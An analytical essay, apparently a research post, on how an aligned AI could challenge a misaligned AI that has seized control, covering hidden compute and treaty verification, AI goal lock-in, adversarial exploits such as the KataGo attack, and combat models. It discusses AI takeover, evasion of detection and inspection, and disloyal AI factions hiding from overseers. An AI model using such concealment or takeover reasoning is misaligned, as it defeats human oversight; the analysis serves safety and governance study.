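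The challenger would have some advantages. It would know who its enemy was, and it might have less to lose from drastic measures. Vermeer's condition for a nuclear pulse is that it must hurt the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back, and an incumbent that owned most of the world's computers and power stations would have the most to lose. But people in the incumbent's territory might still depend on those power stations for water and food, and an aligned challenger would have to take that into account.

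The challenger would also face the clean-up problem on a much larger scale. If the incumbent kept copies of itself at 10,000 sites and the challenger had a 99.9 percent chance of clearing each one, it would miss about ten on average. To have a 90 percent chance of clearing them all, it would need a 99.999 percent chance at each site.

The challenger might not have to find every copy at once, though. A copy on a forgotten storage drive controls no factories or weapons, and a challenger that had taken over the incumbent's data centers would have far more resources to contain whatever was left. Shulman's argument about rich defenders and poor attackers would then favor the challenger. As in the model of the spreading program, the challenger would have to take machines and power supplies from the incumbent faster than the surviving copies could win them back.

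## Could a challenger be built under constant surveillance?

The builders of a challenger would have to finish it before the incumbent noticed and struck. Nobody has tried to hide an AI project from a hostile AI. The nearest research comes from designers of treaties that would limit advanced AI, who have had to ask how large a project a cheating country could hide. They measure projects in H100-equivalents, where one equals the computing power of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

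### What an AI project gives away

Chips are the easiest part to trace. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors for AI, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to its data center. Chips already in use are harder to account for. Of the 20.2 million in their count, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million missing.

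Smuggling gives some idea of how well tracing works in practice. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or 3 percent of the world's total. The plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists may have detected anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price. However, the smugglers only had to get the chips past American controls, since reselling them is legal in China, whereas a challenger in the incumbent's territory would have no safe destination for its chips.

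A running chip also uses electricity and turns it into heat, which is much easier to notice at a large site than at a small one. Koopmanschap and Barten give these figures:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary cooling units |

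The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW is based on a single automated classifier, which spotted every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

Electricity records could help reveal a hidden data center, because data centers draw nearly the same power day and night. But so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, and a 100 kW site could pass unnoticed among millions of commercial customers. A project could also generate its own power, though it would then have to hide the power plant too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers already produce more.

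Large AI data centers are easy to spot during construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks the largest sites through satellite images and permits, reports that they go from empty land to operation in under two years. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme hiding place, the seabed. Seawater would cool the chips well and, except in shallow, calm water, would probably mask their heat. But building there takes similar skills to building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do, and the world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, so observers could watch the shipyards and the ships.

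Repairs would be an even bigger problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, something interrupted the run about every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and nobody could open the sealed containers to fix the hardware. Teague and colleagues think a cheating country would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land.

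A small site is less visible than a large one, but many small sites have to exchange data to train a model together. This exchange is becoming easier. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reports a Google DeepMind method that uses bandwidth about 100 times more efficiently, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the success of decentralized training as a challenge for detection. But each extra site gives inspectors another chance to discover the project. If they had a 1 percent chance of finding each of 100 sites in a year, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and its traffic might lead them to the others.

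Finally, people could reveal the project. MIRI, a research institute that has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to progress. One of its researchers guesses that without the top 500, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate. A treaty's inspectors could keep track of 500 people. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* says that the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the secret and the number of people who know it. If each person had a 2 percent chance of giving the project away in a year, a secret shared by 20 people would have about a one in three chance of getting out that year, and one shared by 500 almost certainly would. Real secrets sometimes last longer. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people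 in an illegal biological weapons program, and Western governments learned its true scale only from defectors.

### How much could escape human inspectors?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that countries could check compliance with many AI agreements without speculative new technology, but undeclared chips are the weak point.

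Researchers agree that very large sites would be hard to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets the threshold at about 100,000 H100-equivalents and says inspectors could locate large data centers in days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody were hiding them, but they can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000.

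Other estimates cover all the hidden chips in a country or the world, which might be scattered over many places. The MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says that nobody knows. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly control the world's AI chips. The project expects the two countries to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a secret effort with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The project's *Additional research for Plan A* discusses a related estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof.

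These numbers are uncertain. The 10 MW limit for satellites rests on one public study, and intelligence agencies may do much better. Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have barely investigated active concealment. Members of the AI Futures Project still had different intuitions about secret projects after months of work. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that it may be unclear who is using even a well-studied site.

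### When the inspector is the incumbent

In the territory it controls, an incumbent would be free of many of the limits on human inspectors, who need access to a country's airspace for aerial surveillance and the cooperation of its utilities for power monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis for simplicity, and an incumbent could ignore those problems in practice.

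The entrenched AI could also inspect every building that might hide a challenger. Suppose five million buildings each use enough electricity to conceal 100 H100-equivalents. A thousand inspection teams that each visited one building a day would need nearly 14 years to see them all, while 100,000 teams of robots would need 50 days and could then start again. Small sites escape satellites because they look ordinary from outside, but that would do little to hide them from inspectors who can go inside.

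An incumbent wouldn't need proof either. A government has to be fairly sure before it accuses a nuclear power of cheating, but an incumbent could cut off or destroy a building on slight suspicion if it didn't care about the people nearby. The AI Futures Project's range is therefore too favorable to a challenger, because the range includes everything short of proof.

Human spy agencies can already do a lot against a single target. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes operations lasting years in which specialists analyze a site's power use and electromagnetic emissions while others recruit insiders and tamper with hardware. An incumbent AI might do this to every suspicious site at once. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and may undermine secure electronic communication. It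 concludes that human agents will matter more, partly because AI will flood the world with false information. An incumbent that owned the sensors would have less trouble with false information, but it might find few people willing to spy for it except out of fear or for pay.

No study has estimated how small a project an incumbent could find. My guess from the published figures is that these advantages would probably lower the minimum detectable size from tens of thousands of H100-equivalents to hundreds or fewer. That minimum would fall gradually, because the incumbent would need time to build its robots and inspect old buildings. A project that had its chips and site before the takeover would have an advantage over one that started later, but it couldn't easily replace failed chips because the incumbent would control the factories.

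A few hundred chips might still be useful. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a human brain has about one petaFLOP per second of computing power (a thousand trillion calculations) and an H100 chip has one to four. A container of 100 H100s could therefore run the equivalent of 100 to 400 brains, if software became as efficient as the brain. Running a trained model also takes far less compute than training one, so the easiest challenger to hide would be one that people had trained before the takeover.

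The treaty estimates apply better to a challenger in a region the incumbent didn't control. The incumbent would rely on satellites, spies and hacking there, like one country watching another. But it might attack the region without first finding the project.

### Do falling compute needs help?

Epoch AI has estimated that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability about threefold a year. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so together the two trends cut the electricity needed almost fivefold a year.

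Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that the largest training run two years after its publication could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. To train an equally capable model with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which satellites start to miss data centers, a project would need methods 250 times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, that takes five years. If the incumbent could find anything above 100 H100-equivalents, it would take a little over nine.

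These times assume that the hidden project benefits from everyone else's research. After a takeover, it might have to make the improvements itself or steal them. If its methods improved only 1.5-fold a year, it would need more than 13 years to get down to 10,000. If the incumbent's detection threshold halved each year, the project would never get below it.

It is unclear how much a small team could improve its methods without many chips. MIRI's post cites early research finding that about two thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments need a large run to confirm them, and a reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* thinks about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Another reader expects researchers to find a radically more efficient learning method that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware,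 which would defeat any attempt to find projects by their chips. Astral Codex Ten says that agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI.

However, matching a fixed capability is much easier than matching the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent starts with 2.5 million H100-equivalents, doubles them every year and uses the same methods as the challenger. After five years, better methods let a challenger with 10,000 H100-equivalents do what the incumbent could do at the start. They don't narrow the gap, though, because the incumbent uses them too, and by then it has 80 million H100-equivalents, 8,000 times as many as the challenger.

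The old capability might be enough for some tasks, such as proving a small kernel secure. But in a contest of strategy or a race to design weapons, the challenger would face the incumbent's present abilities.

### A rival inside the incumbent

A challenger that arose among the incumbent's own systems would need no chips, power or buildings of its own, so the incumbent would have to detect it from its behavior and messages. OpenAI's staff failed at a version of this task when they didn't grasp the importance of the messages its agents were exchanging before the attack on Hugging Face. An incumbent could read everything its systems wrote, but the systems doing the reading might belong to the faction it was looking for.

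The faction could also be large from the beginning. Davidson and colleagues point out that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few secretly disloyal systems. If the incumbent unknowingly copied a system that was still loyal to people, the copies would be loyal to people too. This is the most favorable case for an aligned challenger, but it depends on the incumbent missing that loyalty in a system it had ample time to examine.

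Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In*, give reasons to expect few such splits. Human regimes end through foreign intervention, the aging and death of their rulers, social or technological change, and rebellion. An AI doesn't age, and it can store a detailed digital record of its goals. It can keep several copies and correct any that differ from the majority.

Suppose the incumbent stores several copies of a record, and each copy of a digit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have changed, which happens about three times in a trillion checks. With five copies, the majority is wrong about once in a hundred quadrillion checks. Keeping the copies far apart also makes it unlikely that one local disaster would destroy them all. The incumbent could compare its working systems with the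 record and replace any that had drifted with fresh copies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI-run institutions could pursue almost any goals in this way for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

Error correction protects the record of an AI's goals, but it can't show that a new kind of system will pursue them. An incumbent that wants a more capable successor therefore has to solve the alignment problem for its own goals. If those goals sat in a separate file that learning never changed, the incumbent could improve everything else and keep the file. Today's models store whatever goals they have in the same billions of numbers as their abilities, so further training can change both.

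Even if the incumbent checked its successors far better than people had checked it, it would have to succeed every time. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of keeping the previous one's goals, the chance of ten in a row doing so would be about 60 percent. A failure would most likely produce another misaligned AI, which would help an aligned challenger only if it fought the incumbent and left an opening.

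Finnveden and colleagues also consider an extreme precaution, in which the institution prevents any reasoning that could plausibly change its values, even if that halts progress in philosophy. A reader of their work replied that this could slow technology too, because developing new technology often means answering philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely. Refusing to build successors would protect the incumbent's goals even better, but its abilities would stop improving. As the compute needed to match them fell, they would gradually come within reach of a small hidden project.

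## Can a weaker AI beat a stronger one by finding an exploit?

An AI built by a small hidden project would probably be weaker than the incumbent, but it could still win if it knew of a mistake that the incumbent reliably makes. Such a mistake differs from a software flaw because every program would run as intended, but the incumbent would make a disastrous choice. The clearest example comes from the board game Go, where researchers trained a program that beats one stronger than any human, even though the program they trained loses to beginners.

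### The attack on KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. They capture a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines how the game might continue. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman once it examines more than about 128 positions per move.

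The attacking program started by playing at random and trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It planned ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers could see the network's output for any position but not its internal workings. They trained the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo first and switched to stronger ones as it improved.

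Researchers trained an attacker that tricked the Go AI KataGo into ending games while KataGo was behind on points. Training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo, but the trick failed once KataGo searched even a little. The researchers then blocked the trick with a simple rule and trained a new attacker, using 14 percent of KataGo's training compute and about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. The new attacker won 97 percent of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 36 of 50 games.

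The new attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then encircles the ring. KataGo could easily escape by capturing the small group, as an amateur would, but it doesn't detect the threat. It usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it loses the ring. Wang and colleagues took five games KataGo had lost and returned to the last position in each from which it could have won. KataGo chose a losing move every time, even after examining a billion positions.

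The attacker isn't good at Go. It ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and a novice on the team beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its trick by studying its games, then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

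### Could more training remove the weakness?

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after the researchers gave the attacker about 50 percent more training, it won 47 percent of its games against the improved KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. One was KataGo's own practice on ring positions, which had continued for over a year. Another was nine rounds in which they trained an attacker against KataGo and then trained KataGo to resist it. They also trained a Go program from scratch with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defense:

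| Defense | Positions examined per move | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Practice on ring positions | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

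The defenses made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 percent of its games at 512 positions won only 4 percent at 4,096. The last row is poor evidence that exploits take little compute to find, because the new program had far less training than KataGo and its attacker used nearly five times as much compute as the program did. Still, no defense stopped every attack. Most of the new attackers used variations on the ring that look much the same to a person. One used a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take the attacker's stone in return because of the rule against repeating a position.

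Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore certain kinds of position. An incumbent that trained mostly against its own copies could have similar blind spots. But in the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist their known attacks.

### Do more capable AIs have fewer blind spots?

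KataGo was exploited despite its strength, but more capable systems might still be somewhat harder to exploit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that each tenfold increase in an image-recognition model's size cut the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. However, those attacks were disturbances such as random noise and shapes covering part of the picture, which are easier to resist than an opponent that learns from its failures.

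In a public contest to make AI agents misbehave, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found little or no consistent link between an agent's capability and its resistance. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found a weak link. When researchers interfered with the agents' work, the scores of the three most capable models fell, on average, less than half as much as the others'. But two DeepSeek models with nearly equal capability differed more than tenfold on one test. An incumbent's general ability would therefore be a poor guide to whether it had a weakness like KataGo's.

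### When the better player starts with less

Exploits are a rare way to win. A player with better judgment can also beat an opponent who has more resources, and handicap chess games help measure how much that judgment is worth. Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human, plays such games without one or more of its starting pieces.

The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these games on his home computers, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a blitz match 14–2 to the chess engine Leela when it started without a knight, and another 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, starting without a rook, won 39 blitz games against players in the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost 9.

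Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a harder test, in which Leela gave up its queen in exchange for only a knight. Several grandmasters tried to beat it over a series of blitz games, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, by 20 points to 14. Many players found that Leela would let them repeat moves for a draw when it was far behind, but a draw didn't win the prize.

Extra time helped the humans. In the Jerusalem tournament, players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Starting without a rook, Leela still won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, but these opponents were much weaker than Nakamura. Kaufman estimates that under these time limits a strong grandmaster could score evenly against Leela if Leela started without a knight.

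In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, starting each game with a two-stone advantage. He had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The two stones were worth about 17 points, and in the second game, which he won, he tried to keep that lead by settling large parts of the board early and avoiding fights, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A challenger trying only to hold a protected territory could similarly keep its dealings with the incumbent few and simple.

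These handicaps are small compared with an incumbent's advantage. By the usual piece values, a full chess army is worth 39 pawns, so a player without a rook faces an opponent with about 15 percent more material, and a player without a queen faces one with 30 percent more. A challenger with a tenth of the incumbent's resources would be more like a player who starts with only a king, a knight and a pawn. Leela also has much better judgment than its opponents, whereas a challenger would probably be behind in both judgment and resources.

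### How an incumbent differs from KataGo

KataGo was an unusually convenient target. It stayed the same throughout the attacker's training, kept no memory of earlier games and couldn't refuse to play. There was no limit on how often the attacker could lose, and the attack took a million games. Against an entrenched AI, each failure might reveal the challenger. If each failed attempt carried a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance of 100 failures going undetected would be about 0.6 percent.

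The challenger would therefore need to practice in private, ideally on a stolen copy of the incumbent's decision-making system. It could also practice on an older version, if people had kept one from before the takeover. That might not be enough, because in Go, an attack trained against an early version of KataGo worked poorly on later ones. But Pelrine, who understood why the attack worked, could use it against a program it had never been trained on. A challenger that understood an old weakness equally well might recognize it in a new system.

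An incumbent could also replace its models before a challenger finds an exploit. Suppose it trains a new model for a month on all its compute, and the challenger has a hundredth as much compute. An attack that needs 5 percent of the model's training compute would take the challenger five months, and one that needs 26 percent would take more than two years. An incumbent that kept its systems unchanged to protect its goals would be a fixed target, as KataGo was.

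Constant adaptation doesn't guarantee safety, though. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote programs to attack and defend a humanoid robot, and each side revised its programs in response to the other. The robot always reached its goal without an attack. Under attack, it reached the goal in 10 of 40 runs without a defense and in 25 of 120 with one, so the defenses hardly helped overall. They fixed particular problems, but the attackers then found ways around the fixes.

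The incumbent would also learn from being exploited. A Go program that learned from its games would probably have stopped falling for Pelrine's trick after a loss or two, and Tseng and colleagues suggest defenses that update while an attacker is still searching. A challenger might therefore be able to use each exploit only once. Once is enough in Go, where losing one large group usually loses the game, but an incumbent with thousands of sites could lose a few to a blunder, repair the weakness and retaliate.

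In some ways a real contest would be easier for the attacker than Go. A Go player can only pass or place a stone on one of 361 points, and the rules never change. The incumbent would have to handle a much wider variety of situations, and Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because they expected it to be one of the easier settings for making an AI robust. But the incumbent could also look for the challenger's blind spots, with far more compute. People might help protect an aligned challenger by noticing weaknesses it misses, since almost any amateur Go player can see the danger in the ring that KataGo misses.

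### Small forces that overthrew empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three conquests by small European forces to argue that a small AI might take over the world without an overwhelming advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and in a little over two years brought down the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him for months. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His opponents also had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons.

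Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of this success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He gives much of the credit to the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese, for example, had been building forts along the African coast for more than a century.

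Readers objected that disease explains most of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro, killed the emperor and his heir, and set off the civil war that was underway when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90 percent, they would still have been vastly stronger than the Spanish, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. One reader answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90 percent. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos. He withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories, but he isn't a historian, and he didn't explain in the post what had changed his mind.

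A stronger objection to the idea that small forces won these wars is that they had many local allies. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of whom joined him because they resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo himself calls local allies crucial to Afonso's success. In these cases, a small group organized a large coalition that already had reasons to fight.

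A challenger would find fewer such allies. Copies of a single AI that share its goals have no reason to rebel, and if robots did all the work, the incumbent wouldn't depend on people who might. Capturing the ruler wouldn't work either, because another copy could take over. The closest equivalent to Pizarro's ambush would be stealing the secret keys that the incumbent's machines use to recognize its orders, but the incumbent could guard against this by requiring several separate copies to approve important orders.

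The incumbent would also usually have the Europeans' advantages in technology and experience. A challenger would have a better chance if the incumbent still relied on human workers, or had absorbed AIs from other developers that kept their own goals. These workers and AIs could help the challenger as the Aztecs' resentful neighbors helped Cortés, for example by sharing knowledge of the incumbent's habits and giving access to its machines. The incumbent would have good reason to replace them as soon as it could.

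## What would decide a physical war between AI-run industries?

If the challenger can't win by exploiting a software flaw or a blunder, the two sides may have to fight with machines. Suppose the incumbent has ten times as many, a modest advantage for an AI that controls most of the world's industry. Whether the challenger could make up for that with better machines or tactics depends on how much numbers matter in the kind of war they fight.

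### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester described attrition with two pairs of equations. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives both. Let I and C be the numbers of incumbent and challenger machines still working, and let i and c be their quality, meaning how many enemy machines each one destroys per day. If every machine can see an enemy and aim at it, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

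dI/dt = −cC

dC/dt = −iI

Dividing the first equation by the second gives iI dI = cC dC, and integrating gives

iI² − cC² = constant

Under the square law, a side's strength is the quality of its machines times the square of their number. If the incumbent starts out stronger by this measure, it stays stronger, so its machines can't run out first. Numbers are squared because a larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more machines.

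If both sides instead fire blindly into an area, a shot is more likely to hit something when the area holds more machines, so losses depend on both numbers:

dI/dt = −cCI

dC/dt = −iIC

Dividing now cancels the numbers and leaves iI − cC = constant. This is the linear law, under which strength is quality times numbers.

A side that faces ten times its own numbers needs more than 10 times the enemy's quality to win under the linear law, and more than 100 times under the square law. With 1,000 incumbent machines against 100 challenger machines, the battle ends like this:

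| Challenger's quality, relative to the incumbent's | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Incumbent wins with 995 left | Incumbent wins with 900 left |
| 50 times | Incumbent wins with 707 left | Challenger wins with 80 left |
| 200 times | Challenger wins with 71 left | Challenger wins with 95 left |

In the first row, the square law lets the incumbent destroy 100 equally good machines at a cost of five.

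According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), the linear law suits ancient hand-to-hand fighting and modern indirect fire such as artillery, while the square law suits fighting in which each side shoots directly at the other. A challenger would want to aim its own shots while scattering and hiding its machines so that the incumbent had to fire blindly. An incumbent with good surveillance could prevent that.

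The challenger could also try to fight the incumbent's forces one group at a time. MacKay shows that, under the square law, splitting an army into N equal groups that the enemy fights in turn divides the army's strength by N. If the challenger's 100 machines could catch the incumbent's 1,000 in ten groups of 100, they would need only a little over 10 times the quality of the incumbent's machines. Against 100 groups of ten, slightly better quality would be enough. An incumbent with thousands of sites to guard might well spread its forces that thinly, but the challenger would have to finish each fight before help arrived.

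A few very good machines might also do better than the square law predicts, because a large force can't fire all its weapons at them at once. MacKay finds that the early fighting then roughly follows the linear law, and the smaller side can win it. As the larger force shrinks, the square law applies again, and the smaller side may still lose.

### How well do the laws fit real battles?

The data from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 fit the square law closely, but almost any smooth curve seems to fit them. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis in which the square law accounts for 99 percent of the variation. The linear law accounts for 90 percent, and a third law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, accounts for 94 percent.

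Larger land battles fit much worse. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews studies of the 1943 battle of Kursk between Germany and the Soviet Union. In one study, which counted only the troops fighting each day, the linear law accounted for 62 percent of the variation and the square law for 29 percent. In another, which used overall force numbers, no law accounted for more than about 10 percent. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither of Lanchester's laws fitted that campaign. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) counts nine tests on the institute's historical data, none of which could establish the square law or, really, the linear law.

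One generalized version of the laws lets the exponent on numbers take any value, not just 1 or 2. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles whose results imply an exponent of 0.7. With that exponent, a side outnumbered ten to one would need only about five times the quality to match its opponent. But the best-fitting exponent varies so much between battles that MacKay considers this kind of model of little use for predicting any particular one.

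Other advantages often outweighed numbers. The Dupuy Institute describes an analysis in which the smaller force won so often that the force ratio was a poor predictor of the winner. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) summarizes a study of battles since 1600 in which better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and better intelligence by 26. Historians rated these factors knowing who had won, so the figures for leadership and morale may be too high.

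Some of the reasons Lanchester's laws fail might not apply to machines. Pincombe and colleagues found that for most of the battle of Kursk, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans used each day was unrelated to how many German troops were fighting. Robots that fired whenever they had a target would come closer to Lanchester's assumptions. Other reasons would still apply. A large battle consists of many small ones, and commanders send more forces where they expect more trouble, which makes it hard to tell how much an advantage in numbers contributes.

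### What are the challenger's odds?

Lanchester's equations leave no room for luck, so the side with more strength always wins. Contest success functions allow for it. The economist Gordon Tullock's ratio form gives the challenger's chance of winning as

p = C^m / (C^m + I^m)

Here C and I are the resources each side commits, and m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. A challenger with a tenth of the incumbent's resources has about a 9 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and about a 1 percent chance if m is 2. Hirshleifer notes that Lanchester's laws are the extreme case in which m is infinite.

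Hirshleifer's difference form is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(I − C)))

where k plays a similar role to m. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, illustrates the disagreement with small and large armies. The difference form gives 1,001 fighters against 1,000 the same chance as two against one, while the ratio form gives that chance to 2,000 against 1,000. The table compares the two forms for a challenger, with m set to 1 and k to 0.25:

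| Challenger's resources | Incumbent's resources | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 10 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% | About 2 in 10 billion |

The first row makes more sense as the share that Hirshleifer expected a side to keep after giving up than as a chance of victory, because a challenger with no forces can't remove anybody. A hidden remnant might survive this way, but it would not threaten the incumbent.

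The other rows matter more for a war between growing industries. If both sides double in size, the challenger's chance of winning stays the same under the ratio form but falls sharply under the difference form. Jia and Skaperdas trace the two forms to different kinds of luck. In the ratio form, luck multiplies a side's strength, as when a plan works half as well as expected. In the difference form, luck adds or subtracts a fixed amount, as when a storm sinks ten ships, and that matters less to a larger fleet.

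There is little evidence on whether the ratio form or the difference form is right. Jia and Skaperdas report that Hwang's estimates favor the ratio form for seventeenth-century European battles. The main dataset for the Second World War records only the ratio between the two sides' combat power, so it can't be used to test the difference form.

### Taking ground and holding it

The challenger must take the incumbent's territory to remove it, but can survive by holding its own. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the ratio form that gives one side's effort extra weight. If the defender's effort counts three times as much and m is 1, a challenger with a tenth of the incumbent's resources has a 23 percent chance of holding its own territory and a 3 percent chance of taking the incumbent's. If m is 2, those chances fall to 3 percent and 0.3 percent.

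Garfinkel and Dafoe model an invasion in more detail. An attacker can strike at N points along a front. Only a limited force, M, can fight effectively at any one point before the machines get in each other's way. To break through at a point, the attacker needs B times the defender's force there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force D evenly, while the attacker packs as many points as it can. At each fully packed point, the force that gets through is

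M − B × D/N

or nothing if this is negative. (Once the defender has filled every point, M replaces D/N.)

Take a front with ten points, room for one unit of force at each, and a two-to-one requirement. If the incumbent always has ten times the challenger's force, an invasion goes like this:

| Challenger's force | Incumbent's force | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 |
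| 4 | 40 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 |

Once the challenger has half a unit at every point, even an incumbent with a thousand times its force can't get through, because only one unit fits at each point. A shorter front needs fewer defenders, so the challenger could hold four points with two units, instead of the five it needs to hold ten.

That is the best argument for a small protected territory, but it covers only one attack. In the last row, the incumbent loses ten of its 50 units and the challenger loses all five of its own. The challenger would then have no units left to stop a second wave, unless its factories could replace them before that wave arrived. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds wouldn't change their general finding, that growth in both sides' forces first helps the attacker and then the defender, but they haven't explored this in depth.

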